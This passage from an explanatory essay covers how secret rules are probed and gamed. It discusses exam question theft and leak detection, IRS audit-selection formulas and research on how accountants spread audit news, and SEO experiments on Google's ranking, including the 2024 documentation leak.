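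ETS later published *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006), which simulates thieves who take an adaptive test, memorize its questions and pass them on to later candidates. According to Liu and colleagues, anyone in the simulation who meets a stolen question gets it right. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing questions and found that the damage could be very severe. The most vulnerable method picks the most informative question subject to a Sympson-Hetter limit, probably because the limit restrains only the most popular questions, so the computer keeps choosing from a fairly small group.

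Theft did the most damage when it happened early in a pool's life. If a pool is used for 100 days, questions stolen on the first day can help nearly all of its candidates, while questions stolen on day 90 can help only the last tenth. Organized thieves can sign up as soon as a new pool opens. Ordinary candidates who post questions online may do so at any point, on average halfway through the pool's life.

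Examiners can also divide their questions among several pools. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, worked out when several pools expose a candidate to fewer stolen questions than one large pool, assuming the computer chooses questions at random. They proposed an adjusted arrangement that does better than either.

Splitting a pool may not help on its own. The examiner could divide the invented pool's 500 questions into two pools of 250, use both at the same time, and assign each candidate to one at random. A thief would then have a 50 percent chance of getting the pool that contains a particular question, but would be twice as likely to remember the question if they got that pool. The two effects cancel out, so 22 thieves still expose 49 percent of the next test on average. If eleven thieves go to each pool, they expose slightly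 more.

Using the two pools one after the other helps the examiner if the thieves and their customers take the test at different times. Twenty-two thieves who all take the test while the first pool is in use recover 74 percent of that pool but nothing from the second, so customers who take the test after the switch have wasted their money. Customers who take it before the switch are better off than they would have been with one large pool, so the examiner has to retire the first pool before many of them arrive.

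Rotation is also difficult because, as Zara (2006) notes in *Defining Item Compromise*, no testing program has enough questions to change pools every day without repeating many of them. Zara mentions a national exam where some people seemed to treat their first attempt as a study session. A program can at least block questions that a returning candidate has already seen, but the candidate may still get questions that a friend has described.

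### Detecting leaked questions

When these precautions fail, the examiner has to notice that a question has leaked. Adaptive tests make this easier in one respect. The computer gives a question mainly to people whose ability matches its difficulty, so the share who get it right should stay about the same, whether strong or weak candidates happen to be taking the test that month. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues use, this share is about

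(1 + √(1 + 8c))/4,

where c is the chance that someone with very little ability answers correctly by guessing. For c = 0.2 it is 65 percent. If the share who get the question right starts to climb, some candidates probably knew it beforehand.

A simple detector compares recent answers to a question with earlier ones. If 80 of the last 100 candidates got the question right when the usual figure is 65, the result is about three standard errors too high. That would be good evidence if the examiner checked only one question, but an examiner who checks 3,000 should expect two or three such results by chance. A smaller window of recent answers reacts faster but gives more erratic results. Limiting how many candidates see each question also slows detection. It takes 500 candidates to collect 100 answers to a question that one in five sees, and nearly 1,700 if only 6 percent see it.

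Leaks can also spread gradually. To simulate this, Liu and colleagues assume that the share of candidates who already know the answer, t days after the leak, is

1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the speed at which the question spreads. With λ = 0.1, about half of the candidates know it after a week. If the others still get it right 65 percent of the time, the overall share of right answers rises to 83 percent.

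Their detector fits a curve to the daily share of wrong answers instead of using a window:

π(t) = π₀ × [1 − exp(−e^(α + βt))].

Here t counts days of testing, π₀ is the share of wrong answers before the leak, and α and β determine when and how fast the share falls. The detector flags a question if β is reliably below zero. It then estimates the start of the leak as the day when the share of wrong answers fell to 90 percent of π₀. The examiner can use this date to decide whose scores to review. In simulations the method detected both fast and slow leaks accurately without raising more false alarms than intended. Liu and colleagues also applied it to 2,905 question records from a large testing program that changed its pool every ten days.

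An examiner can also look for candidates who do far better on questions the examiner suspects have leaked than on the rest, since these candidates may have seen the suspected questions in advance. This requires the examiner to know which questions to suspect. The method also becomes less reliable when many questions have leaked, because answers learned in advance then distort the estimate of the candidate's ability.

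Even a clear statistical change does not prove a leak. A question about HIV, to use Zara's example, would have been much harder in 1983 than in 2006. He therefore recommends also looking for copies in circulation. How often a question has appeared is a poor substitute for such evidence, because a question can leak after a single showing or stay secret after hundreds of thousands of people have seen it.

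Eight years after the Kaplan affair, ETS detected a leak in the GRE from national score changes. According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan had posted remembered questions on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. The GRE board's chairwoman said in Government Technology that the board looked at score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only where candidates used those sites. Only verbal scores had increased sharply. ETS suspended the computer test there and went back to paper. The candidates had shared questions without a company to organize them, and the extra question pools ETS had promised after 1994 had not stopped them.

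### The SAT

Everyone at a sitting of a paper test gets the same questions, so one complete copy exposes the whole test if the examiner uses it again. The College Board regularly reused versions of the SAT, its test for admission to US colleges. Education Week (2016) describes an investigation by Reuters, which had obtained a confidential College Board presentation. By that account, half of the SAT versions in stock in 2013 had leaked in whole or in part.

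Test-preparation companies helped to spread reused SAT questions. Prothom Alo's *Chinese co helps students game SAT* reports that New Oriental, a large Chinese company, posted a reading passage on its website three days after US students had seen it. In NDTV's *How Asian Test Prep Companies Exposed the New SAT*, a manager at Sanli, a Shanghai chain, suggested that the remedy was a steady flow of new questions, with each test used only once. He added that he would welcome further reuse because it was good for business.

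The College Board cut back on reusing SAT tests but did not stop. THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017) reports that it reduced overseas test dates from six a year to four and had said it would reuse tests less. *Was the SAT Leaked?* (Gewertz, 2018) reports that in August 2018 US students apparently received a test that the College Board had already given in Asia. Copies had reportedly been online for weeks.

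The College Board then replaced the paper test with a digital one. It says in *How will the digital SAT be more secure?* that every student gets a unique test, which makes it "practically impossible to share answers". This prevents anyone from selling a single answer key for the whole exam, but two unique tests can still have many questions in common. If the College Board draws questions from a shared pool and reuses them, candidates can still collect the pool piece by piece.

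By January 2026, people had posted what appeared to be copies of recent digital SAT questions on social media and on websites based mainly in China, and had sold them through the messaging service Telegram, according to a New York Times report that Currier excerpts. The College Board had not managed to shut down one of the sites, bluebook.plus. Leaked questions give buyers a direct advantage only if the College Board uses them again.

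Several of the College Board's changes in 2026 concern students' devices. Since August, its testing app, Bluebook, has run on Chromebooks only in a locked-down "verified mode". Its *SAT Testing Rules* (2026), revised in September, forbids disabling the app's security features or using unauthorized smart devices. Some cheating does not depend on old questions. In April, the College Board sued the makers of Auto SAT, a $499.99 program that allegedly passed questions to a chatbot during the exam and displayed the answers on the student's screen.

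*SAT and AP exam answers sold nationwide*, an investigation by the school newspaper Tatler, also found people selling questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which the College Board runs for high-school students. In some cases, the sellers got questions from students on the US East Coast and sold them further west before the exam began there. The newspaper confirmed exact matches for four exams. Even an exam paper that is used only once can leak if some candidates start three hours after others.

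In November 2026 intruders also got into some of the College Board's account systems. As of 2 December, College Board (2026) had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its store of test scores and content. A theft from that store could have exposed questions that no candidate could have remembered, because none had seen them yet.

### The LSAT

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT for law-school applicants, stopped online testing in mainland China after the October 2025 exam. It offered no other kind of testing there, so the LSAT was no longer available on the mainland. That August, LSAC's executive vice president, Susan Krinsky, wrote in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that individuals and companies in mainland China were organizing misconduct on virtually every standardized test.

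LSAC then ended remote testing for most candidates worldwide, starting in August 2026. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, the exceptions are people with certain medical needs and those who live more than 180 miles from a test center. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky reports that remote candidates were about 40 percent of test takers but accounted for most of the scores LSAC held. A held score does not prove cheating, but the disproportion was a reason to expect fewer problems at test centers.

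Test centers can slow the theft of questions by making them harder to record. In the invented pool, a candidate with a hidden camera would bring back all 30 questions instead of the 15 they could remember. It would take 12 such candidates to expose half of the next test, compared with 23 relying on memory. Supervisors can take away the camera, but candidates still leave with whatever they remember. Krinsky herself says in-center testing is "not a panacea".

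### Whether machines can write questions fast enough

New questions are expensive because, as Gewertz explains, examiners have to write them, review them, try them out on students and revise them. In 1994 Cole said that ETS did not have an infinite supply. Education Week's *The Test No One Needs* (1995) reports that ETS was already trying to generate questions by computer, which looked feasible for mathematics but not for verbal subjects. Language models can now draft large numbers of questions of both kinds.

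Suppose an examiner wants to replace the hypothetical pool of 500 questions before thieves have exposed more than 20 percent of the next test. Seven thieves are enough to expose about that much, even if the computer uses all the questions equally. If one thief sits the test each week, the examiner needs 500 new questions every seven weeks, or about 3,700 a year. By comparison, the two or three new paper tests needed in 1995 took fewer than 500 questions that year.

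A language model could easily write 3,700 draft questions, but the examiner would still have to find out how difficult each one is. An adaptive test cannot choose questions or calculate fair scores without that information. Many exams get it by mixing a few unscored trial questions in with the real ones. If each new question needs 500 trial answers and each candidate answers five trial questions, testing 3,700 questions a year takes about 370,000 candidates. The GRE had about 400,000 a year in the 1990s. A smaller exam would not have enough candidates to test that many questions.

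A model would therefore be most useful for predicting how candidates will perform on a new question. If good predictions reduced the trial from 500 answers to 100, about 74,000 candidates would be enough. With perfect predictions, an examiner could give every candidate entirely new questions, and a list of remembered questions would be useless. Poor predictions would make some people's tests harder than others' without the examiner knowing. Machine-written questions can probably outpace people who rely on memory if the exam is large and can run the trials. For a small exam, that depends on how good the predictions are.

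New questions do not help if candidates have found a trick that works on every question of the same type. In October 1993 ETS tried out a series of "pattern-i.d." questions on the GRE. Ferreira worked out a way to answer them without the reasoning they were meant to test. After Kaplan showed ETS the method, ETS withdrew the series from future exams.

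## Tax preparers and secret audit rules

Tax preparers have to infer the rule a tax authority uses to pick returns to audit, whereas test-takers can remember exam questions and pass them on. The best-known such rule is the secret formula behind the DIF score, which the IRS has used since 1971.

### How the DIF score ranks returns

DIF comes from "discriminant function", a statistical method for telling two groups apart. *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, Hiniker's account from inside the agency, explains how the IRS built the formula. In fiscal year 1986, Americans filed about 102 million individual returns and the IRS audited about 1.1 million. Around 1960, employees still chose returns by reading them. Computers then flagged any return that met at least one criterion on a list, but this produced far more returns than the IRS could audit. Counting how many criteria each return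 met gave a rough ranking, but it treated every criterion as equally important.

To find better weights, the IRS needed examples of returns that did and did not deserve an audit. It took them from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, under which it audited a random sample of returns in depth every three years. (The National Research Program has since replaced it.) A random sample includes returns that the IRS would not normally pick, so the agency could also see which of those deserved an audit.

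The IRS split the sample into classes by income and by whether a return included business or farm income, and built a separate formula for each class. Within a class, it compared returns whose tax rose a lot after the audit with returns whose tax barely changed. It then took each line of the return, divided the reported amounts into about ten ranges, and calculated for each range

L = (share of large-change returns in the range) / (share of small-change returns in the range).

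In Hiniker's invented example, 20 percent of the large-change returns reported between $201 and $225 on a certain line, but only 8 percent of the small-change returns did, so L is 2.5. For amounts above $450 the shares are 1 and 5 percent, and L is 0.2. A return's score is

S = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₖLₖ,

where each λ is the weight of one line. The weights allow for overlap, so that two lines with much the same information do not count twice. The IRS dropped lines that added little until 10 to 15 remained. If the line in the example has a weight of 2, an amount between $201 and $225 adds 5 points to the score, and an amount above $450 adds 0.4.

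The IRS would audit only the highest-scoring returns, so the order of those scores mattered most. It removed the low-scoring returns from the sample and refitted the formula to the rest, which improved the ranking at the top by 10 to 15 percent. In a trial on 13,000 new returns, auditors examined every return that the formula or an older method had chosen. The formula was the best at finding large changes.

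The IRS starts with the highest-scoring returns and works down as far as its staff can manage, so the cutoff for an audit changes with its budget.

This rule would be hard for an outsider to learn. Fifteen lines with ten ranges each give 150 point values, and every class of return has its own set. The outsider never sees the score, only whether an audit followed, and many audits have nothing to do with the score. In Hiniker's day, about a third came from other sources, such as wage statements from employers, refund claims, audits of related returns and random selection. The IRS also updates the formula from time to time.

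### What the law protects

Section 6103 of the US tax code lets the IRS keep the formula secret. The agency need not disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this exemption in 1981, after an appeals court sided with Susan and Philip Long, who had sought data from the random audits under the Freedom of Information Act.

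The data need as much protection as the formula, because Hiniker describes the method in enough detail that a statistician with the same sample could probably fit a similar formula. But no law can hide audits from the taxpayers who go through them, or from their preparers.

### Aczel's thresholds

Amir Aczel, a statistics professor who became interested in the IRS after an unpleasant audit of his own, tried to work out the formula from returns he had collected. The Los Angeles Times' *Tips on How to Keep Off the IRS’ Audit List* lists his thresholds. For people with their own business, he put the "caution point" at deductions of 52 percent of business income. Above 63 percent, he said, the computer was sure to flag the return. For itemized deductions, the personal expenses that taxpayers list one by one, the two figures were 35 and 44 percent of income. For farms they were 59 and 67 percent.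 He also said that people who filed in August instead of April were much less likely to face an audit.

Some experts doubted that Aczel had worked out the formula, though they agreed that business returns attract many audits. Gary Iskowitz, a former IRS examination chief, told the newspaper that these returns have the highest rate of noncompliance. An experienced preparer could know this without statistics.

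Aczel's thresholds partly fit Hiniker's account, because the formula sorts amounts into ranges, so a slightly larger deduction can add several points at once. But crossing one threshold doesn't determine whether a return is audited. Suppose that going above 63 percent adds five points, and that this year the IRS has enough staff to audit returns that score 30 or more. A return with 20 points from its other lines would score 25 and not be audited, while one with 26 would score 31 and be audited. Aczel's figures may describe returns that were often audited, but they cannot be the whole rule. He also attributed about 90 percent of audits to ratios on three tax forms, which is hard to reconcile with the third of audits that came from other sources in the 1980s.

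The IRS would welcome some of Aczel's advice, such as keeping good records and attaching explanations of unusual expenses. But filing in August is gaming in Bambauer and Zarsky's sense because, if it works, it lowers the risk of an audit without making the return more accurate.

Intuit's tax software, TurboTax, brought the same idea to a mass market with its Audit Risk Meter, which rated a customer's risk of an audit. Intuit later removed the meter from the online product. A software company has far more returns to study than Aczel could have collected, but it doesn't automatically find out which of them the IRS audits. Without that information, it can only apply what is already known about audits. A customer could change a deduction and see how the rating changed, but would learn only how the meter works.

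### What Italian accountants pass on

The Italian study by Battaglini and colleagues gives much better evidence of what preparers do with news of audits. For the 2020 draft, they matched the tax returns of 4.7 million sole proprietors with the audit files for incomes earned from 2007 to 2013. The data covered about 20 million returns and 107,000 accountants. Each return carries its accountant's code, so they could see which taxpayers shared an accountant and which moved to a new one.

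Tax authorities do not audit people at random, which makes the effects of audits hard to measure. For example, if an authority concentrates on a trade whose incomes are about to recover, the recovery can look like a result of the audits. To deal with this, Battaglini and colleagues used a division of labour between two Italian agencies. The Revenue Agency, which starts 97 percent of the audits, chooses them from data in the national tax registry. The Guardia di Finanza, a police force, also relies on what its officers learn on the ground.

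The Revenue Agency gave the researchers the data its algorithm uses, but not the algorithm itself. The data include two warning signs for each return: a reported income below the minimum that experts expect for the trade and area, and a business figure outside its normal range. Among taxpayers who look alike in all these data, the agency's choice of whom to audit should be close to random.

The researchers tested this by looking at incomes, sales and costs in the taxpayer's province and trade a year later. Once they controlled for the registry data, these figures no longer differed between taxpayers audited by the Revenue Agency and unaudited taxpayers. Some differences remained for police audits, so the researchers excluded those audits.

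The researchers also tried to predict which returns the tax agency would audit. Their 158-variable model scored 0.056 on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the average audit rate and 1 is perfect prediction. Machine-learning methods that could choose from 273 variables reached at most 0.072. The researchers trained the models on about half a million cases, roughly 2,000 of which ended in an audit. More data might have improved the models, and no model can do well if the final choice is partly chance. But even with the agency's own data, the researchers could seldom tell which returns it would audit. An accountant with 31 clients has far less data and would need decades to detect even a doubling of the risk.

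#### Like-minded clients

Clients of the same accountant tend to evade tax to a similar degree. Auditors found that the people they audited had hidden about 33 percent of their income on average. When evasion among an accountant's other clients was one standard deviation higher, a taxpayer's own evasion was 2.7 percentage points higher. To check that this was not just a local pattern, Battaglini and colleagues randomly reassigned taxpayers to other accountants in the same province and trade 1,000 times. The link was statistically significant in only 0.4 percent of these runs.

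Part of the resemblance comes from how taxpayers choose accountants. Taxpayers who left an accountant with many evaders as clients tended to move to another such accountant. This was also true of about 206,000 taxpayers who had to move because their accountant had closed. This pattern also counts against the theory that some accountants make mistakes on all their clients' returns, since carelessness would not explain why clients move from one such accountant to another.

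The sorting is fairly loose, however. Among taxpayers who had to switch accountants, when the new accountant's clients had hidden a share of their income ten percentage points higher, the old accountant's clients had hidden a share only about one point higher. The true link may be stronger, because the figures for many accountants are based on very few audits.

#### News of other clients' audits

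To separate sorting from the spread of information, Battaglini and colleagues compared each taxpayer's reported income across years. Taxpayers reported 7.5 percent more income the year after their own audit, and 1.5 percent more after an audit of at least one other client of their accountant. The response was stronger when the audited client resembled them. An audit of a client in the same trade raised reported income by about 3.5 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for a client in a different trade.

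Taxpayers might also hear about audits from neighbours or colleagues. The researchers found no significant effect from audits of similar people nearby who had different accountants, but the margins of error were so wide that they could have missed an effect several times larger than 1.5 percent. In another, more convincing placebo test, they again randomly assigned taxpayers to other accountants in the same province. Audits of those accountants' clients had a significant effect in only 1 to 2.4 percent of runs.

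The two drafts agree fairly well about the first year but not about the longer run.

| | 2019 draft | 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 2.5 million in seven regions | 4.7 million in the whole country |
| Reported income one year after own audit | +7.7% | +7.5% |
| One year after another client's audit | +1% | +1.5% |
| Three-year total after own audit | +16.6% | +11.9% |
| Three-year total after another client's audit | +9.7% | +2% |

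The 2020 draft also initially reports three-year totals of 16.6 and 10 percent. These fall to 11.9 and 2 percent when the researchers control for the characteristics of the audited returns in all three years, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

The change also weakens one piece of evidence that accountants learn about the selection rule. In the 2019 draft by Battaglini and colleagues, an audit of another client had a larger effect after three years than after one. In the 2020 draft, they suggest that accountants learn more about the agency's policy as they see what inspectors look into during an audit. But with the full controls, the effects in the three years are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 percent, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

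A 2 percent rise in reported income becomes substantial across an accountant's 30 other clients. The researchers estimate that an audit adds about €3,500 to the audited taxpayer's reported income over three years, and about €11,200 to that of the other clients combined. Their national totals, however, are €1,315 million of extra income from audited taxpayers and only €731 million from other clients. The total for other clients counts the indirect effect once per accountant, although there were nearly six audits for every accountant concerned. The indirect effect is therefore larger than the direct one only if clients keep responding to second and later audits.

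The choice of accountant can also affect a client's risk of being audited. According to the 2019 draft, the Revenue Agency is more likely to audit people whose accountants have a history of clients evading tax. Someone who hires such an accountant for help with evasion may therefore attract the agency's attention.

### Visits to American employers

*Heard it through the Grapevine*, by Boning, Guyton and colleagues, reports an American experiment that avoided the problem of non-random audits. The experiment covered 12,172 firms that an IRS algorithm had marked as at risk of falling behind on employment taxes, which include the income tax that employers withhold from wages. At the start of 2015, the IRS randomly chose 4,209 of these firms for a visit from an IRS officer and another 4,069 for a letter. The remaining 3,894 heard nothing. Firms that were still at risk three months later got a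 second visit or letter.

Visited firms paid an average of $10,233 more over the next year than firms that heard nothing. Letters had little effect. Boning and colleagues then looked at other clients of the visited firms' preparers, about 23 for each visited firm. They compared firms whose preparers had the same number of at-risk clients, so only chance determined which preparers had a client on the visiting list. On average, each visit led the preparer's other clients to pay another $12,258 in total, or 1.2 times the direct effect.

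The other clients' payments did not clearly rise in the first two quarters, but by the fourth each client was paying $243 more. The delay makes sense if most firms talk to their preparers only occasionally.

Both versions of the study found that other clients paid more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the $12,258 estimate runs from about $1,100 to $23,400. The earlier version, Boning, Guyton and colleagues' *Heard it Through the Grapevine* (2018), put the effect through preparers at only 13 percent of the direct effect. It converted percentage changes into dollars, which gave a direct effect of $107,878 in the first quarter alone, compared with $3,686 in the later version.

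Boning and colleagues found no such effect among all the clients of a visited firm's preparation firm, whichever preparer they used. Over the year, these clients paid an estimated $39 more each, which is indistinguishable from zero, while clients of the same individual preparer paid $537 more. A chain of tax offices can learn faster than a single accountant only if its employees combine what they see, and the experiment found no sign that news of a visit spread through a whole preparation firm. However, each visited firm shared its preparation firm with 98 others on average, so even a small effect on each could add up to a large total that the experiment could not detect.

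### News from the neighbours in South Africa

South African firms seem to learn about audits from their neighbours. *Tax Enforcement Spillovers* (Lediga, Riedel and Strohmaier, 2020) uses 3.73 million business tax returns from 2009 to 2015 to compare firms in the same municipality and year that did and did not have a recently audited neighbour. Each additional audit within 100 metres raised a firm's reported tax by about 0.7 percent. For firms that had only one such audit nearby in the whole period, the rise was 5.8 percent. The effect faded after about two years. Sharing a tax practitioner with an audited firm had no clear effect on reported tax, and the estimate was slightly negative.

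This may be partly because only 32 percent of South African firms use a tax practitioner, compared with 97 percent of the Italian sole proprietors. A typical South African firm shared a practitioner with 0.4 recently audited firms, so there was less of an effect to find. Still, the result is a reason not to assume preparers are the main channel everywhere. Geography mattered less in the American experiment, where firms in the same postal area as a visited firm did not pay more tax overall.

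The rise in reported tax in South Africa came from audits that found nothing to correct. An audit of this kind within 100 metres of a firm raised the firm's reported tax by 1.3 percent, while audits that led to a higher tax bill had no clear effect on neighbours. Lediga and colleagues suggest that owners may talk about an audit that cleared them but keep quiet about one that raised their tax bill.

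Audited taxpayers themselves can respond differently. Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro, in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, found that Italian taxpayers did not become more compliant after an audit that assessed no extra income. They may have learned how little the inspectors could find, while a neighbour might hear only that the inspectors had come.

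### A threshold that firms can see

Accountants can also spread knowledge of a threshold. In the province of Buenos Aires, suppliers collect part of a shop's turnover tax when they sell to it, and pass the money to the tax authority. Suppose a shop sells goods for $100 and owes 5 percent, or $5. It bought stock for $50, and the supplier collected 1 percent of that, or 50 cents. If the shop reports sales of $10, its tax comes to 50 cents, which the supplier has already paid. Reporting even less would contradict the supplier's records and make detection more likely.

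Garriga and Tortarolo (2019), in *Do Accountants Influence Their Client’s Behavior?*, found that monthly returns from 2017 bunch sharply at this point. Some firms may reach it honestly, in a month of poor sales or unusually large purchases, but the bunching is so precise that Garriga and Tortarolo suspect under-reporting. They linked firms to accountants through shared email addresses and found that sharing an accountant predicted this behaviour better than sharing an industry or location. As in Italy, this may be partly because like-minded firms choose the same accountant.

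When the tax authority audited one client, the accountant's other clients also began to report more tax. So the same accountants who may have spread a way to pay less tax may also have spread news of the audit, which led other clients to pay more.

Each firm can see in its own tax account how much its suppliers have withheld, so nobody had to infer this threshold from audits. The case is still a useful comparison because it shows what returns look like when many taxpayers know a threshold and aim for it.

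### Audit news and the selection rule

The evidence from Italy, the United States and Buenos Aires indicates that news of audits travels through preparers and that, on average, their clients then report or pay more. It does not show that any preparer worked out the authority's rule for selecting returns. A client who hears about an audit may simply conclude that audits are more common than expected and report more to be safe.

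In the American experiment, the IRS chose at random which at-risk firms to visit, so preparers had no rule to recover and could not infer from one visit which firm would be next. Other clients of the visited firms' preparers still paid more. The Italian estimates also rely on the part of the selection that looks random after accounting for the registry data.

The best evidence, though not proof, that accountants learn about the audit rule is that Italian clients respond more strongly to the audit of another client in the same trade. An accountant who warns dentists that the tax agency is auditing dentists has learned something about its priorities, but this is much less than knowing which combination of income and expenses would put a particular dentist at risk. Dentists may also respond more strongly simply because another dentist's audit alarms them more than a plumber's.

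If preparers had worked out an audit rule, they should be able to predict audits among returns they had not used to infer it. Their clients should face fewer audits than other taxpayers who evade just as much. Some clients would report less income once they learned they were safe, and their returns might bunch just below a threshold, as in Buenos Aires. For example, if many preparers believed Aczel and were willing to adjust their clients' figures, business deductions would bunch just under 52 percent of income. Average reported income could rise even if a few clients behaved this way, but the rise is not evidence that they did.

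### Clear law and ambiguous law

Whether a preparer makes clients more honest also depends on how clear the law is. Steven Klepper, Mark Mazur and Daniel Nagin argued in *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (1991) that preparers enforce the law where it is clear and exploit it where it is ambiguous. A preparer who helps a client break a clear rule risks a penalty and a damaged reputation. When the rule is open to interpretation, the preparer can use expert knowledge to support a claim that the client might not have dared to make alone.

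The American experiment fits the first half of this argument. An employer clearly has to hand over the tax it withholds from wages, so a preparer who hears of a visit has good reason to tell other clients to pay. How much of a car's cost counts as a business expense is less clear. Knowing the audit rule would be especially valuable in such cases, because a preparer could tell clients which doubtful claims were unlikely to trigger an audit.

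Preparers have less reason to enforce even clear rules if they lose nothing when clients break them. Battaglini and colleagues point out that Italian accountants are not liable for their clients' evasion. Garriga and Tortarolo say the same of accountants in Argentina, who do not even have to disclose which firms they work for. In both countries, evasion or apparent evasion clusters by accountant, even though the rule against hiding sales from the tax authority is clear.

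## Search-optimization firms and experiments on a secret ranking

Search engine optimization (SEO) firms can probe a secret rule much more freely than tax preparers can. A firm changes a client's web page, waits for the search engine to read it again, and checks whether its ranking has changed. Much of this work concerns Google, whose rankings anyone can look up for free.

The firm also gets far more feedback. If it records the first ten results for 1,000 searches every day, it collects 10,000 ranks a day, while an Italian accountant may wait two years to see one audit. Most of those ranks belong to the pages of competitors and strangers. Because these pages are also public, the firm can compare each rank with much of what the search engine evaluated, whereas a tax preparer cannot read the returns of a rival's clients.

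Some inputs to the ranking stay hidden, such as how many people click on a competitor's page. Anyone can look up a page's rank, but only the site's owner can change the page to see how the rank responds. A firm with many clients has more traffic records to study and more pages to experiment on than any single client does.

### Correlations, split tests and invented words

The cheapest method is correlation. The firm downloads the pages that appear for thousands of searches, measures features such as length, speed and links from other sites, and calculates which features go with a high rank. This can narrow a long list of possible ranking factors, but it cannot show whether a feature raised the rank. A famous retailer may have fast pages but rank well because shoppers search for it by name. A high rank can also bring in links, since people link to pages they can find, which are often the ones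 that already rank high.

Google's engineers ran into a similar problem. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit from the government's antitrust case against Google, contains notes of a conversation with the company's vice president for search. The notes describe an early signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. Links near the top got more clicks because of their position, so an engineer had to correct for that.

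A split test avoids confounding by changing pages on purpose. In *How to build a SEO experiment framework (full guide with examples)*, Chang describes the basic tool from his work at Pinterest, a picture-sharing site. It is a short program that sorts pages into groups and logs their traffic. A shop with 100 product pages could pick 50 at random, add the price to their titles, and compare the two groups' visits from Google a month later. If Google updates its ranking during that month, the update applies to both groups, so most of its effect cancels out.

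Clearbit's *B2B SEO*, a company guide, recommends at least 100 similar pages for such a test, but that is only enough to detect large effects. Suppose the change in a page's traffic from one month to the next has a standard deviation of 50 percent. The difference between two groups of 50 pages then has a standard error of

0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. The new titles would have to raise traffic by about 28 percent for the shop to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To detect a rise of 5 percent, it would need nearly 1,570 pages in each group. A firm could reach that number by running the same test for 32 clients with 100 pages each.

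A split test can still mislead. Adding a price to a page's title may attract more clicks without changing the page's rank. If two pages on one site compete for the same search, the changed page may take visitors from the unchanged one, which makes the effect look larger than it is. Results are also slow because search engines revisit and re-rank pages gradually, according to the documentation of Statsig, which sells testing software. Google also holds a patent on misleading testers with temporary changes in rank.

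Without a comparison group, the errors can be much larger. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, describe changes to their own company's website, Glasp. In January 2026 they began rewriting titles and summaries on its question-and-answer pages, adding new pages and merging duplicates, to attract more visitors from ChatGPT. By May, ChatGPT was sending those pages 6.1 times as many visitors as in January, but it was also sending 3.5 times as many to the rest of the site, which they had not changed. After allowing for this and for an earlier upward trend, they estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82. They also looked for jumps at dates when they had changed nothing and found some nearly as large (p = 0.16), so the improvement may have been due to chance.

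A firm can exclude competing pages from a test by inventing a word. It publishes two pages that contain the word and differ in one feature, then searches for the word. One pair proves little, because the expected page would come first half the time by chance, but chance alone would put the page with the feature first in six out of six pairs only once in 64 attempts. Such a test can establish that the search engine uses a feature, such as a word that appears only in the description of an image. But it reveals little about how much the feature matters, because a feature that decides between two otherwise identical pages may never affect the ranking against real competitors with links, visitors and a history.

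*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) applies the idea to AI search services, which write an answer and cite web pages. The researchers made up six topics, published between one and 20 articles about each on the Chinese platform Sohu, and asked ten services five questions per topic. Citations rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20. Adding articles to a single topic over time would also have given the services longer to find them, so the researchers used a separate topic for each number of articles. With only one topic for each number, however, differences between the topics could explain part of the rise. ChatGPT and the Chinese service Qwen never cited the articles.

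A page can also rank differently for different searchers. According to the Justice Department's notes, one of Google's signals counts clicks separately by location and type of device, so a plumber's page might come second on a phone in Leeds and ninth on a laptop in London. A site owner who checks only from the office may mistake a local result for a general one. Firms can reduce this problem by checking from many places with browsers that have no search history.

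### What the 2024 leak confirmed

On 27 March 2024, Google accidentally published internal documentation for its search system in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 May. Outsiders could use it to check what they had inferred. Erfan Azimi, who runs an SEO business, showed it to Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the SEO software company Moz. Fishkin described the leak in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024) and asked Mike King, founder of the agency iPullRank, to analyse the documents. In *Secrets from the Algorithm* (2024), King counted 14,014 attributes, each a kind of data that Google's systems can store. ProMarket reports that Google confirmed the leak was authentic but said some documents might be outdated or incomplete.

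The industry had been right that clicks affect rankings. Fishkin tested whether searches and clicks affect them in several experiments between 2013 and 2015. Google's representatives repeatedly denied using clicks this way, and one of them, Gary Illyes, called such theories "generally made up crap". The leaked documentation lists good clicks, bad clicks and the result that held a searcher's attention longest in connection with a system called Navboost.

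Sworn testimony had already provided stronger evidence. In October 2023, Nayak testified in the antitrust case that Navboost dated back to about 2005, and agreed that it helped find and rank results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) quotes Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, describing Navboost as "just a big table" of how many clicks each page got for each search. According to the notes of Nayak's 2025 call, Navboost uses the latest 13 months of data.

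SEO firms had also inferred that Google rates whole sites as well as single pages. Fishkin created a score for this, called Domain Authority, although Google's representatives said the company had no such measure. The leaked documentation includes an attribute named "siteAuthority" and links it to Q*, which Nayak described as Google's measure of a page's quality. The firms were therefore right that Google rates whole sites, but the leak cannot show how closely Fishkin's score matched Google's.

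The evidence for the "sandbox" is weaker. Many SEO consultants believed that Google held new sites back for a time, but a Google representative denied this. King thinks the denial is refuted because the documentation mentions using a site's age to sandbox "fresh spam". But a filter for new spam sites is much narrower than a delay for all new sites.

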